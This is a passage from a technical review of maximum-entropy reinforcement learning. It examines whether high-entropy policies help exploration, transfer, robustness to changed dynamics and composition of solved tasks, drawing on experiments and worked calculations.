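Replacing ExpGen's exploring policy with random actions removed most of its gain over PPO. This is good evidence that, in a maze, an agent that is unsure what to do benefits more from purposeful exploration than from random actions. Training a single policy on a weighted sum of game reward and exploration reward improved on PPO but did worse than ExpGen.

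ExpGen's advantage doesn't extend to every game. On Heist, where the agent must find keys, it scored 7.4 against PPO's 2.4. But on Plunder it scored 5.5 against PPO's 7.8, and on BigFish it scored 6.0 against 18.5 for a method that learns to ignore irrelevant visual details. Exploration helps an agent navigate, but not if its main difficulty is recognising familiar objects in new colours.

In *Explore-Go*, the agent explores at the start of every training episode, so it learns to solve the task from more of the states it could reach.

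### Objections to broad coverage

Worst-case regret may be the wrong criterion. Suppose 95 per cent of future tasks require the agent to be in room 1, and the rest are split equally between rooms 2 and 3. An even spread of time across the rooms gives a regret of 1.10 on every task. Spending 95 per cent of the time in room 1 and 2.5 per cent in each of the others lowers the average regret to 0.23, although the worst case rises to 3.69. An engineer with a rough idea of the likely tasks would normally start with the uneven spread.

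The regret argument also assumes that every reward is equally worth preparing for, including a reward for lying upside down in a particular pose. Most of a robot's possible states are, like that pose, not needed for any task. A robot arm with six joints, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, has 10¹² possible states. The benchmark's 2 million steps of pretraining could visit at most one in 500,000 of them. An agent that tried to cover them all evenly would spend almost all its time in states that no task needs.

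Skills learned without a task reward have the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues ran DIAYN on its own, its behaviours were diverse but only occasionally solved the task.

Learning to cover the states can also take a lot of computation. For a world with 1,000 states, Hazan and colleagues guarantee getting within 0.1 of the maximum state entropy after about 260 million rounds, each of which trains a new policy. That is an upper limit, and practical methods need far fewer rounds. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids a major part of the computation by calculating a high-entropy policy without repeatedly running the agent to see where it goes, though the tests were in deterministic grid worlds.

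In URLB, pretraining takes 20 times as many steps as fine-tuning. Even if an engineer uses one pretrained policy for all four tasks on a robot, pretraining takes 500,000 steps per task, compared with 100,000 for fine-tuning. Pretraining is worthwhile only if its steps are easy to collect or if many more tasks will follow. Zisselman and colleagues note that exploring during a real task can also be dangerous, since one wrong action may cause a disaster.

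Proponents of diversity can aim for something narrower than an even spread. The method of Hazan and colleagues can also steer an agent's visits towards any distribution of states a designer specifies, such as one concentrated on poses in which a robot is upright. SMERL rewards diversity only among behaviours that already do well on the source task. Both approaches spend less time on useless states, but, like a broad source task, they depend on the designer anticipating what later tasks will need.

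## Whether a high-entropy policy learns the next task faster

A clean test would train several agents on one source task with the same algorithm, varying only how much entropy each agent keeps. The agents would reach about equal scores on the source task, then learn the target task with the same procedure, temperature, learning rate and set of transferred networks. If the high-entropy agents learned faster, the entropy they kept from the source task would be the likely reason. The pretraining results for SEMDICE don't provide this test, because they compare ways of covering states. The experiments below come closer, but some change the algorithm along with the entropy, and others change only how random the agent is after the task has changed.

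### The hallway experiment

In the best-known test, Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot in an empty space, with a reward equal to its speed in any direction. Soft Q-learning at α = 0.1 produced a policy that ran quickly in a randomly chosen direction, while DDPG, trained on the same reward, settled on one arbitrary direction.

They then fine-tuned the robot in three new environments. In a wide hallway the reward was still speed, but the walls blocked sideways movement. A narrow hallway required a more exact heading, although the robot could use the walls to guide itself. In a U-shaped maze the reward depended on closeness to a target, so the robot had to learn a curved path. Averaged over ten runs, the soft policy learned faster than a DDPG agent that started from random weights, and the DDPG policy from the empty space was a poor starting point.

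For example, suppose a hallway requires a heading within 15 degrees of one direction, so that one heading in 12 works. A robot that picks a new heading every episode succeeds about once in 12 episodes and can learn from those successes. A robot that always heads the same way succeeds every time in one training run out of 12, but in the other 11 it never succeeds unless added noise turns it far enough.

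The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because soft Q-learning and DDPG also differ in how they estimate values and how they train the network that chooses actions. Haarnoja and colleagues don't describe a soft Q-learning agent trained from random weights, so part of the advantage over DDPG could come from the algorithm rather than the pretraining. Part could also come from the Q-network, if they carried that over too, since a robot that has run in every direction has learned values for all of them.

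The hallway tasks are also special cases of the source task. A policy that can run in any direction can already run along a hallway, so fine-tuning only has to remove the other directions. The result is therefore weak evidence about target tasks that need behavior the source task discouraged. The U-shaped maze is a harder test because the robot must turn partway through.

Haarnoja and colleagues also wanted a nearly deterministic policy by the end of fine-tuning, so they cut α from 0.1 to 0.001 within the first 20 of 200 epochs. An action with a soft Q-value 0.01 below the best is 0.9 times as likely as the best at α = 0.1, but about 22,000 times less likely at α = 0.001. Over the same 20 epochs, they reduced the sampling network's set of random inputs to a single value, so the network gave one action per state. The only randomness left in the agent's actions was the exploration noise that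 both algorithms used. Any benefit from the retained entropy must therefore have come in the first tenth of fine-tuning, after which training was close to standard reward maximisation.

An appendix to the same work comes closer to the clean test by showing the robot's paths in the empty space after training at α = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with several runs at each setting. As α fell, speed had more influence on the robot's behavior, and the robot covered more of the ground. At 0.01 its paths were concentrated in fewer directions. The highest action entropy therefore didn't produce the widest range of movement, which fits the corridor example. But Haarnoja and colleagues report fine-tuning only from α = 0.1. Fine-tuning from all four settings would have shown whether learning speed varies with entropy, although the four policies also differ in how well they do the source task.

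### Which parts of the agent carry the benefit

Besides the randomness of its policy, an agent trained with SAC brings a trained actor (the policy network), a trained critic (the Q-network) and a way of collecting its first data to its next task. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, transferred these three components separately. They used ten tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles everyday objects, and tested all 100 ordered pairs of tasks, including each task followed by itself. Each task had a million training steps, and each setting had ten runs.

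Their measure compares average success over the whole of training with that of an agent that learns from scratch:

transfer = (A − B)/(1 − B)

A is the average success rate with transfer and B is the average from scratch. If B is 0.5 and A is 0.6, the transfer is 0.2, which means the agent closed a fifth of the gap between B and a perfect success rate. A negative value means the old knowledge slowed learning.

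| Carried over from the previous task | Average transfer | Average without same-task pairs | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 0.05 | 30 | 5 |
| Old policy, used to collect the first 10,000 steps | 0.09 | 0.06 | 28 | 9 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 0.19 | 54 | 5 |
| All three | 0.35 | 0.32 | 70 | 1 |

The critic contributed most, and the three contributions were additive. SAC's critic includes future entropy, but Wołczyk and colleagues didn't vary the entropy or remove it from the critic, so we can't tell from their result whether entropy made the critic useful. The result does show that learning a second task faster is weak evidence about the effect of the policy's randomness unless the experimenter treats the critic the same way for every agent. In the hallway experiment, for example, a better-trained Q-network could account for much of the gain.

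The row for the old policy is the most relevant to entropy. SAC normally begins a task by choosing actions uniformly at random, here for 10,000 steps. When Wołczyk and colleagues used the previous task's policy to choose those actions instead, learning was faster on average. The old policy was also much less random. Its training target corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.089 in each action dimension, compared with 0.577 for a uniform choice between −1 and 1. So the agent with less action entropy explored better on average.

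This favours keeping the old policy's behaviour over adding the crudest kind of noise. A policy that can already move the gripper to an object will collect more useful data than one that moves it at random. But the old policy was both skilled and slightly random, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A fairer baseline would have been the old policy with fresh noise added around its usual actions.

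Starting with the old policy helped on the new task, but keeping it in control for too long removed the benefit. Average transfer was 0.13 when the old policy stayed in control for 5,000 steps. At 50,000 steps it was zero, and 44 of the 100 pairs did worse than learning from scratch.

The actor results also depend on whether the agent keeps the network's last layer, which sets the centre and spread of each action. By default each task gets a new last layer, so the old policy's spread is lost. Keeping the old layer raised the actor's transfer from 0.06 to 0.12. Because the old layer carries over both the centre and the spread, the gain can't be credited to the spread alone.

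Wołczyk and colleagues then tested sequences of 20 tasks, made by running the ten tasks twice. Their best agent stored a policy for every earlier task. At the start of each new task, it tried all of them and used the most successful one to collect data. Average transfer was 0.54, compared with 0.36 when the agent started each task with uniform random actions. On the sequence of ten different tasks, transfer rose only from 0.41 to 0.44, which suggests that most of the benefit came from recognising a task the agent had already learned. As in SMERL, the agent chose among separate stored policies, and no single policy needed to be highly random.

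### What happens when the spread collapses

A low-entropy policy may learn slowly for a reason unrelated to alternatives, which is that its network has become hard to train. A trained network's reduced ability to learn something new is called loss of plasticity, and its causes are disputed. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO with Gaussian policies, the usual choice for robots, and traces much of the loss to the shrinking spread of the policy.

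The core of the argument is a short calculation. For a single action a, a Gaussian policy with centre μ and standard deviation σ has

log π(a) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant

1. PPO moves μ by following the slope of this expression, which is (a − μ)/σ².
2. A sampled action typically lies about σ away from the centre, so the slope is typically about 1/σ.
3. The curvature, or how fast the slope itself changes, is −1/σ².

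If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the slope grows about tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold. Gradient descent usually becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. A learning rate that was safe early in training can therefore be far too large later.

PPO also multiplies the slope by an estimate of how much better the action was than average. This could cancel the effect, because actions that lie close together earn similar rewards. Grieco and colleagues rule this out in their theorems only by assuming that certain ratios stay within bounds. They measured the ratios for the gradient result on a robot-arm task and found that the values neither shrank toward zero nor grew extremely large. They had no efficient way to estimate the corresponding ratios for curvature.

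To test the predicted growth directly, they reset σ to its starting value every 500 iterations during training. Gradient size scaled roughly as σ^−1.2 and curvature as σ^−2.2, close to the predicted exponents of −1 and −2. Because σ jumped while everything else changed slowly, this is good evidence that σ drives both. But σ isn't the only cause, since the fitted curvature at the same σ was about nine times higher in the last 500 iterations than in the first 500.

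Grieco and colleagues also prove that as σ shrinks, the steep curvature concentrates in at most as many directions as the number of action dimensions times the batch size. This limit is uninformative for their robot arm, because 7 action dimensions times a batch size of 24,576 is about 172,000, and the policy network has fewer than 7,000 weights.

In Slippery Ant, a standard test for loss of plasticity, a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction of the ground changes to a random value every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapses after about 4 million steps. Earlier researchers prevented this by penalising large network weights, either alone or while also resetting rarely used parts of the network. Grieco and colleagues repeated these runs with 100 random seeds and recorded σ, which collapsed along with the reward in standard PPO but stayed much higher with either remedy.

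The first of two further tests kept standard PPO's shrinking σ and reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². The agent no longer collapsed, but its reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods. Stable training is therefore not enough for adapting to new friction, although the very small learning rate may itself have held the agent back.

The second test ran standard PPO without the weight penalty, using the σ schedule from the run that had it. The reward was about the same as with the penalty, including when the researchers tested the final policies without randomness. On this benchmark, the weight penalty appears to work mainly by keeping the policy random. The agents had no entropy bonus, so this randomness did not require a MaxEnt objective. In the tests without randomness, resetting rarely used parts of the network scored 20 per cent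 lower than the weight penalty alone, although it had looked better in earlier work.

These runs don't show that a policy must be random before the task changes. The copied schedule kept σ high before, during and after each change in friction, so the runs can't separate the effect of high entropy before a change from its effect during adaptation.

### A robot arm with a locked joint

Grieco and colleagues trained 30 policies in simulation to move the end of a seven-joint robot arm to a target position and orientation. They then created a new task by locking the first joint, and continued training for 500 iterations in four groups. Three groups had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. In the fourth, they reset σ once to its starting value of 1. With the reset, the arm solved the new task within 100 iterations, or about 10 million simulated steps. A stronger entropy bonus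 also helped in simulation, but more slowly.

They then ran one policy per method on a real arm, choosing the run with the median simulated reward after 100 iterations. Each policy tried the same 50 targets. The score combines position and orientation errors and is 0.1 for a perfect movement.

| Change made when the joint locked | Average score on the real arm | Standard deviation across targets |
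|---|---|---|
| σ reset to 1 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.01 | −0.009 | 0.030 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.001 | −0.012 | 0.031 |
| Entropy coefficient 0 | −0.013 | 0.031 |

If the orientation were always perfect, a score of 0.045 would mean stopping about 5 centimetres from the target, and a score of −0.01 about 13 centimetres away. The gap between the reset and the other three is far too large to come from chance differences in their targets. But the real-world test used only one policy per method, so it can't show how much the result varies between training runs. The 30 simulated runs per method are better evidence of that variation.

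This experiment shows that randomness helps at the moment of transfer, but not that a policy must retain it from pretraining. Every policy had the same kind of pretraining, with an entropy coefficient of 0.001 and σ reset every 500 iterations, so no group started the new task with more entropy than another. The best-performing group got its randomness from a single change made after the joint locked.

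The result therefore supports restoring entropy more than retaining it. The fresh noise only widened the spread around the old action, so it contained no information about other ways of reaching a target, but it was enough for the arm to find a new way of moving with six joints. The policies also could not store alternatives in that spread, because they were Gaussians with a single σ shared by all states. The experiment does not show whether a more flexible policy, which could keep several distinct movements, would have adapted even faster.

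### Raising entropy when the environment drifts

If randomness is most useful after a change, an agent could raise its entropy weight when it detects one. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, propose a rule for how far to raise it. They model the cost of an entropy weight λ at each step as

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

Here ξ is how far the best policy has just moved, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of being too slow to follow the change, and the second is the cost of unnecessary randomness. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

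λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂)

If one change moves the best policy four times as far as another, the rule therefore doubles the entropy weight.

An agent can't observe ξ, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the value network's errors, which rise when its old predictions stop fitting. They take the 90th percentile of the absolute errors in each batch, smooth it over time and keep the resulting entropy weight within fixed limits. The theory supports the general idea better than the exact method, because the proof ties the learning rate to the entropy weight and assumes that neither ever falls, while the method is meant to lower the weight again when the environment is stable.

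They added the rule to SAC, PPO, soft Q-learning and MEow, a MaxEnt method with a more flexible policy. They tested the agents on 12 tasks, including walking robots and robot hands, in which the goals or physics changed suddenly, gradually, periodically or in a mix of these ways. After sudden changes, they measured how long each agent took to regain its earlier performance. The figures are the total recovery time in a run as a percentage of all training steps, averaged over the 12 tasks.

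| Algorithm | Recovery time, usual entropy control | Recovery time, entropy raised with drift |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| PPO | 12.1% | 8.4% |
| Soft Q-learning | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| MEow | 11.6% | 6.4% |

The SAC baseline's automatic temperature rule aims for a fixed average entropy, and the agent was about as random as usual when each change came. It still took almost twice as long to recover as an agent whose entropy weight responded to the change, so keeping entropy constant was not the best preparation.

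Some of the improvement is unrelated to changes in the environment, though. On the walking-robot tasks, the rule raised SAC's score by 30 per cent with sudden changes and by 24 per cent with none. Sudden changes lowered SAC's score, compared with its score in a stable environment, by 33 per cent without the rule and 30 per cent with it. For PPO on the same tasks, the rule slightly increased this loss, from 25 to 27 per cent. The gains were larger for the other two algorithms, and MEow's loss fell from 27 to 3 per cent.

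In an ablation averaged over the tasks and kinds of change, the rule scored 0.84 and a fixed entropy weight scored 0.78, on a scale where SAC in a stable environment scores 1. The rule also reduced the average loss caused by drift from 31 to 19 per cent. A simpler rule that raised the weight in direct proportion to the same error signal reduced the loss to 25 per cent, but its overall score was only 0.76. So how the entropy responds matters, and more entropy isn't automatically better.

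*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that language models did better in a second round of training if they had kept more entropy through the first.

### Separating retained alternatives from restored noise

None of these experiments compares a policy that kept several good behaviours with one that lost them and then received fresh noise. Such a test needs a policy that can represent several distinct actions in one state, as soft Q-learning and the newer flow policies can. It would train agents on the same broad source task at several temperatures and select versions with about the same source score. Each agent would then start the target task in one of these forms:

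| Starting policy | Learned alternatives | Random at the start of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy policy, unchanged | Kept | Yes |
| High-entropy policy reduced to its best action, plus noise | Removed | Yes |
| Low-entropy policy, unchanged | Few or none | No |
| Low-entropy policy, plus noise | Few or none | Yes |

All four would use the same temperature schedule during fine-tuning. The experimenter would also run each form twice, once with the old critic and once with a new one, because most of the transfer in the robot-arm tasks of Wołczyk and colleagues came from the critic.

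If the unchanged high-entropy policy learned faster than both policies with added noise, its advantage would come from the alternatives it had retained. If all three learned equally fast and the unchanged low-entropy policy lagged behind, an engineer could train without the entropy bonus and add noise when the task changed. If the two versions of the high-entropy policy did equally well and both beat the low-entropy policy with noise, that would suggest high-entropy training leaves something else in the network, such as features learned from more varied experience.

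Choosing the amount of noise is the difficult part. Matching the action entropy of the high-entropy policy can be very unfair. Suppose a robot picks one of 12 headings at the start of a 500-step episode and keeps it. Its total entropy is log 12, or 2.48, which averages only 0.005 per step. Noise with so little entropy at each step would barely change a low-entropy robot's path. The noise should instead be tuned separately, on target tasks that the final comparison doesn't use, and should include both noise that persists over many steps and noise that changes at every step.

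The target tasks should also include one that needs a behaviour nearly as good as the best on the source task, such as running along a hallway, and one that needs a behaviour that earned clearly less reward there. At a low temperature, a soft policy almost never produces the second kind, so if the options argument is right, the policy should have an advantage over noise on the first task and little or none on the second. An equal advantage on both would suggest that the alternative behaviours weren't the cause.

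## Whether high-entropy policies cope with change without retraining

During fine-tuning, an agent can use new experience to make up for a poor starting policy. In zero-shot transfer, the policy stays fixed when the task changes, so it must already contain anything that helps the agent.

Suppose four equally good routes lead to a goal and an obstacle blocks one of them. An agent that picks a route at random in each episode succeeds 75 per cent of the time, wherever the obstacle is. An agent that always takes the same route either always succeeds or always fails, depending on whether that route is blocked. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on any route, both agents average 75 per cent. Randomness improves the worst case, but it improves the average only if the agent can try again within an episode, or if obstacles tend to appear on the route that a reward-maximising agent prefers.

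### A guarantee against changed dynamics

In their 2021 work on robustness, Eysenbach and Levine extend the game from an adversary that changes the rewards to one that changes the dynamics, replacing the probabilities p of each next state with new ones, p̃. They assume that α = 1, that every reward is positive and that episodes last T steps. In each state, they calculate log Σ p/p̃, with the sum over all actions and next states, which is large when the adversary makes a common outcome rare. The adversary must keep the average total of this quantity over an episode at or below a limit, ε.

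The argument turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward.

1. The expected return under the new dynamics is an average over episodes under the old ones, with each return multiplied by the ratio of the episode's new probability to its old one.
2. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The log of the new expected return is therefore at least the average of log(return) + Σ(log p̃ − log p).
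3. By the same rule, log(return) is at least log T plus the average of log r over the episode.
4. The term Σ(log p̃ − log p) acts like an adversary's change to the reward. On average it is at least the total entropy of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, minus ε.

Together these give

log(worst-case return) ≥ log T + average log r + total entropy − ε

Each extra unit of entropy over an episode makes the policy robust to one more unit of the adversary's budget. A higher temperature helps by making the policy more random.

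The 2021 paper's bound is wrong because it omits the final −ε. Suppose an episode has one step, one state and two equally likely actions, each with a reward of 1. The paper's formula then guarantees a return of 2, but the agent always earns 1. Subtracting ε, the budget needed to cover the unchanged environment, gives the correct answer; here ε is log 2. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) note that earlier formulations neglected either the budget or the temperature, and subtract the budget in their own bound.

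This correction makes the guarantee weak for long tasks. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, the next state is a number with random noise of standard deviation 1. The adversary can shift that state by β for a penalty of β²/2 per step, plus a fixed penalty for widening the noise. Over 100 steps, the penalty for a shift of 0.5 is 12.5, which lowers the guaranteed return by a factor of about 270,000.

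For the guarantee to hold, the agent must also train on a pessimistic reward, which is log r divided by the number of steps T, plus the entropy of the environment's response. The logarithm favours steady rewards. A route that gives 10 or 0.1 with equal probability averages 5.05, but its average log reward is 0, so a route that always gives 2 scores higher. If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, an agent trained on an ordinary reward R has a guarantee for the reward exp(TR) instead of R. In a 100-step task, a difference of 0.1 in R changes exp(TR) by a factor of about 22,000.

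Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy term can give the exact worst-case return when the dynamics change. If the reward is the same in every state, changing the dynamics doesn't affect the return, so the correct adjustment is zero, but an entropy term generally isn't zero. Entropy can therefore only provide a lower bound on the worst-case return.

### Practising with its own mistakes

Random actions in training repeatedly push an agent slightly off course, so it learns what to do from nearby states. It keeps this skill even if it acts without randomness in the test. It may also have learned several routes, but a policy that always takes its most likely action usually follows only one of them.

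A third effect comes from valuing future entropy. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) illustrates it with a grid that has a cliff along one edge. The agent can usually move in four directions, but beside the cliff only three moves are safe, so its entropy there is at most log 3 = 1.10, versus log 4 = 1.39 elsewhere. The agent therefore keeps away from the cliff, and a higher temperature moves its path farther from the edge.

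They tested this by training SAC at ten fixed temperatures, with 25 runs each, on a pendulum and on Hopper, with a large penalty for falling. They then ran each policy using its most likely actions, with a random disturbance that was absent in training. The table shows how often the agent completed an episode without falling. A disturbance of 1.6 is 80 per cent of the pendulum's maximum control input, and 0.5 is half of Hopper's.

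| Temperature | Pendulum, disturbance up to 0.8 | Pendulum, up to 1.6 | Hopper, none | Hopper, up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 76% | 96% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Since only the temperature varied, this is good evidence that training with more entropy can make a policy more robust. The agents' own actions weren't random in the test, so the benefit came from safer behaviour learned in training. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters, which suggests that entropy is useful for more than exploration.

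However, the safer behaviour earned less reward. The pendulum was meant to lean towards 40 degrees, but at higher temperatures it stood more upright. Hopper moved more slowly, and in some runs it stood still, which counts as success in the table. The temperature also can't rise indefinitely, because at a high enough temperature the entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty for falling.

### Obstacles, moved pucks and shifted holes

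In Eysenbach and Levine's best-known experiment, a simulated robot arm learns to push a puck to a goal. For the test, they put three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the direct route. The MaxEnt agent often pushed the puck around them, while the standard agent almost always hit them. The standard agent is TD3 in the paper's main text, but in the appendix it is the same SAC code with α reduced from 0.01 to 0.00001. If the appendix is right, the agents differed only in temperature. The blocks were on the route that a reward-maximising agent would choose, so the test is close to the worst case.

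In a second experiment with the puck, the researchers trained agents at several temperatures. Twenty steps into each episode, they moved the puck in a random direction. Every agent did well without this disturbance, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with the larger displacements.

In a peg-insertion task, a search algorithm looked for the worst hole position for each agent. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the shifts were small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the MaxEnt agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. MaxEnt training covered a wider range of changes, but the range was still small.

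Other results from the same work are less convincing:

- On robots whose mass changed after training, SAC with a high temperature matched or beat two methods designed for robustness. Those methods were built on DDPG, an older algorithm, and one of them became the best on Hopper at large masses when it had bigger networks.
- In a button-pressing task, the robot had to cope with a button that had moved. The appendix explains that the researchers shifted the button's position in the robot's observations, so this tested tolerance of a sensor error.
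- On four benchmark tasks, only MaxEnt training scored well against the worst-case reward, r − log π. But the average of that reward is the MaxEnt objective itself, so the result is little evidence about real changes in a task.

Noise that varies with the state, as in a MaxEnt policy, can be better than constant noise added to a standard policy. Eysenbach and Levine compared the two in a navigation task with costly regions near the start and a new L-shaped obstacle later on. The MaxEnt policy was precise near the costly regions and more random afterwards, and it often got past the obstacle. The standard policy with constant noise also got past it, but only by straying into the costly regions. The state-dependent noise needn't come from valuing future entropy, since SACLite, which leaves that out, did as well as SAC in the similar obstacle test by Yu and colleagues.

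### Small disturbances and blocked paths

Ashlag and colleagues argue that action entropy and state entropy protect against different changes. An agent rewarded for action entropy tends to spread its randomness around one main path, which helps with small disturbances, but a large obstacle can block the whole path. Rewarding state entropy encourages the agent to spread its visits over several good paths.

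Their theory has the same division. For action entropy, the worst-case reward in each state depends only on the policy's action probabilities there. For state entropy, it also depends on how often the agent visits the state. The temperature determines how much the adversary can concentrate its changes in a few states. When the temperature is near zero, the adversary can cut the reward in each state by at most ε. At very high temperatures, only the average cut over all states is limited to ε. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, the adversary could then cut the reward in a single state by 10, or move a reward from one state to another, which leaves the average unchanged.

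One study tested whether high-entropy policies cope with change by training agents to cross an empty grid from one corner to the opposite one, then changing the grid without further training. It ran 25 random seeds per method and used the largest entropy weights that reduced the score on the original task by less than 5 per cent. The comparison is fairer than most because the agents did about equally well before the change.

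Agents trained for state entropy clearly beat both those trained for action entropy and those trained with no entropy term when a large wall was placed at random. When small obstacles were scattered over the grid, both kinds of entropy helped, and action entropy was slightly better. When the goal moved to a random place, action entropy helped somewhat and state entropy helped more, especially if the new goal was far from the old one. State entropy also did much better when a wall blocked the puck's path in the pushing task. The objective for the state-entropy agents also included some action entropy to keep training stable, so these results support adding state entropy to action entropy rather than replacing it.

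State entropy is harder to estimate than the return or action entropy. Halving the error takes about four times as many episodes for the return or action entropy, but about 2^D times as many for state entropy with the usual estimator, where D is the number of state dimensions. With six dimensions, that is 64 times as many. An agent that estimates state entropy from one episode at a time can also learn to take a single long route, like the agent that always walks clockwise around the ring of rooms. In the pushing task, using only four episodes per estimate removed most of state entropy's advantage over action entropy. The score on the original task barely changed, so an engineer wouldn't notice the problem without testing the agent in a changed environment.

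### Unseen game levels

New levels of a video game change many things at once, including layout, appearance and starting position. Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, added future entropy to PPO. Their method, EAPO, predicts future entropy separately from future reward and discounts it more heavily, with γ = 0.8, so entropy beyond the next few steps counts for little. They trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested on 100 new ones, with ten runs per game.

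| Score on new levels | EAPO, temperature 0.02 | EAPO, temperature 0.005 | PPO, entropy bonus 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 games, normalised | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| BigFish | 19.9 | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Plunder | 9.0 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Heist | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Climber | 7.4 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| BossFight | 7.5 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

EAPO also beat PPO on the training levels, so part of its advantage is better learning. The comparison between the two temperatures is better evidence about transfer, because the higher temperature was no better in training but scored higher on new levels in 12 of the 16 games. The margin is small, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two averages overlap.

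Part of any such benefit may come from acting randomly during the test. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on eight of these games and scored each one on new levels in two ways, by sampling its actions and by always taking the most likely action. These are averages over six runs per game:

| Game | Sampled actions | Most likely action | Uniformly random play |
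|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| BossFight | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |

Removing the randomness made the Miner agent worse than random play, but it improved the FruitBot agent. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, though the experiment doesn't separate this from other possible causes. Training lasted only 8 million steps, and a better-trained policy might depend less on its randomness.

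Choe and Kim's PPO agent scored 2.1 on Heist, below the 3.15 that Keshari reports for random play, although the two set-ups differ. EAPO's improvement on Heist may therefore mostly come from avoiding a policy worse than chance. Keshari also found that between 32 and 66 per cent of the measured entropy came from buttons with identical effects, which raise entropy without giving the agent more alternatives.

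Zisselman and colleagues found that policies trained to maximize state entropy lost a smaller share of their score on new levels than PPO did in every Procgen game except Ninja. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) reports that starting with higher entropy gave language models no detectable gain on unfamiliar problems.

### Surviving a change and learning a new task

An agent that copes with a change can find later learning easier because, as in the hallway experiment, it still has successes to learn from. But a frozen policy can't learn from them, so in the example with four routes, the random agent would still fail a quarter of the time after a thousand episodes. Kumar and colleagues' SMERL avoids this problem by trying each of its separate behaviours once and keeping the best.

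But robustness can also come from behaviour that is unhelpful for a new task. The Hopper that stands still is very hard to knock over, but it has learned little about running. The upright pendulum resists disturbances because it avoids positions that a different task might require. If the new task were to lean as far as possible, the less robust agent might need less retraining because it already leans further.

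The guarantees also don't describe how quickly an agent learns after a change outside the set they cover. In the grid with a moved goal, the agents had no information about the new location and could only find it by chance. Their higher success rates show better search, but a learning agent would still have to learn a reliable route from those chance successes.

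## Whether solutions to old tasks can be combined or reused

Fine-tuning gives an agent a head start on a new task, but the agent still has to learn it. Composition aims to skip most of that learning by calculating a solution from the value functions of tasks the agent has already solved. For example, if a robot has learned to reach the kitchen and to reach the office, composition should let it reach whichever is nearer.

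*Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that optimal solutions generally don't combine in a simple way because the ordinary Bellman equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima. The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum with a sum of exponentials, and sums are easier to combine.

### Reaching either of two goals

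In a deterministic environment with no discounting, z(s) = exp(V(s)/α) obeys a linear equation, and the sum of any two solutions to this equation is also a solution. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) uses this property to combine solutions.

Take the column of five cells, with α = 1 and a cost of 1.39 for every move. Since exp(−1.39) is 1/4, each inner cell has

z(s) = (z(cell above) + z(cell below))/4

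In task A, the agent gets a final reward of 4.03 at the bottom and a large penalty at the top. The exponential of the final reward, z, is therefore exp(4.03) ≈ 56 at the bottom and effectively zero at the top. Task B swaps the reward and the penalty.

| Cell | z in task A | z in task B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Upper inner | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Lower inner | 15 | 1 | 16 |
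| Bottom | 56 | 0 | 56 |

The sums also satisfy the equation, since (56 + 8)/4 = 16 and (16 + 16)/4 = 8. They are therefore the exact solution to "A or B", in which both ends give a reward of 4.03, and the agent can use them without further training. From the upper inner cell, it moves up with probability 56/(56 + 8) = 0.875.

Todorov also shows that the new policy is a mixture of the old ones, with each weighted by its share of z. In the upper inner cell, task B's policy has a weight of 15/16 and moves up with probability 0.933. Task A's policy never moves up there, so the mixture moves up with probability 15/16 × 0.933 = 0.875, as before.

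The rule needs three conditions:

- **Only the final rewards may differ.** If the costs along the way also differed, each task would have a different equation, and their solutions would not add.
- **There must be no discounting.** With a discount factor, z(s′) becomes z(s′)^γ, which isn't linear. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, showed that linearity holds for total costs, average costs and episodes of fixed length, but not for discounted costs.
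- **Actions must have predictable outcomes.** Otherwise the soft Q-value contains an average over next states, and the exponential of an average isn't the average of the exponentials.

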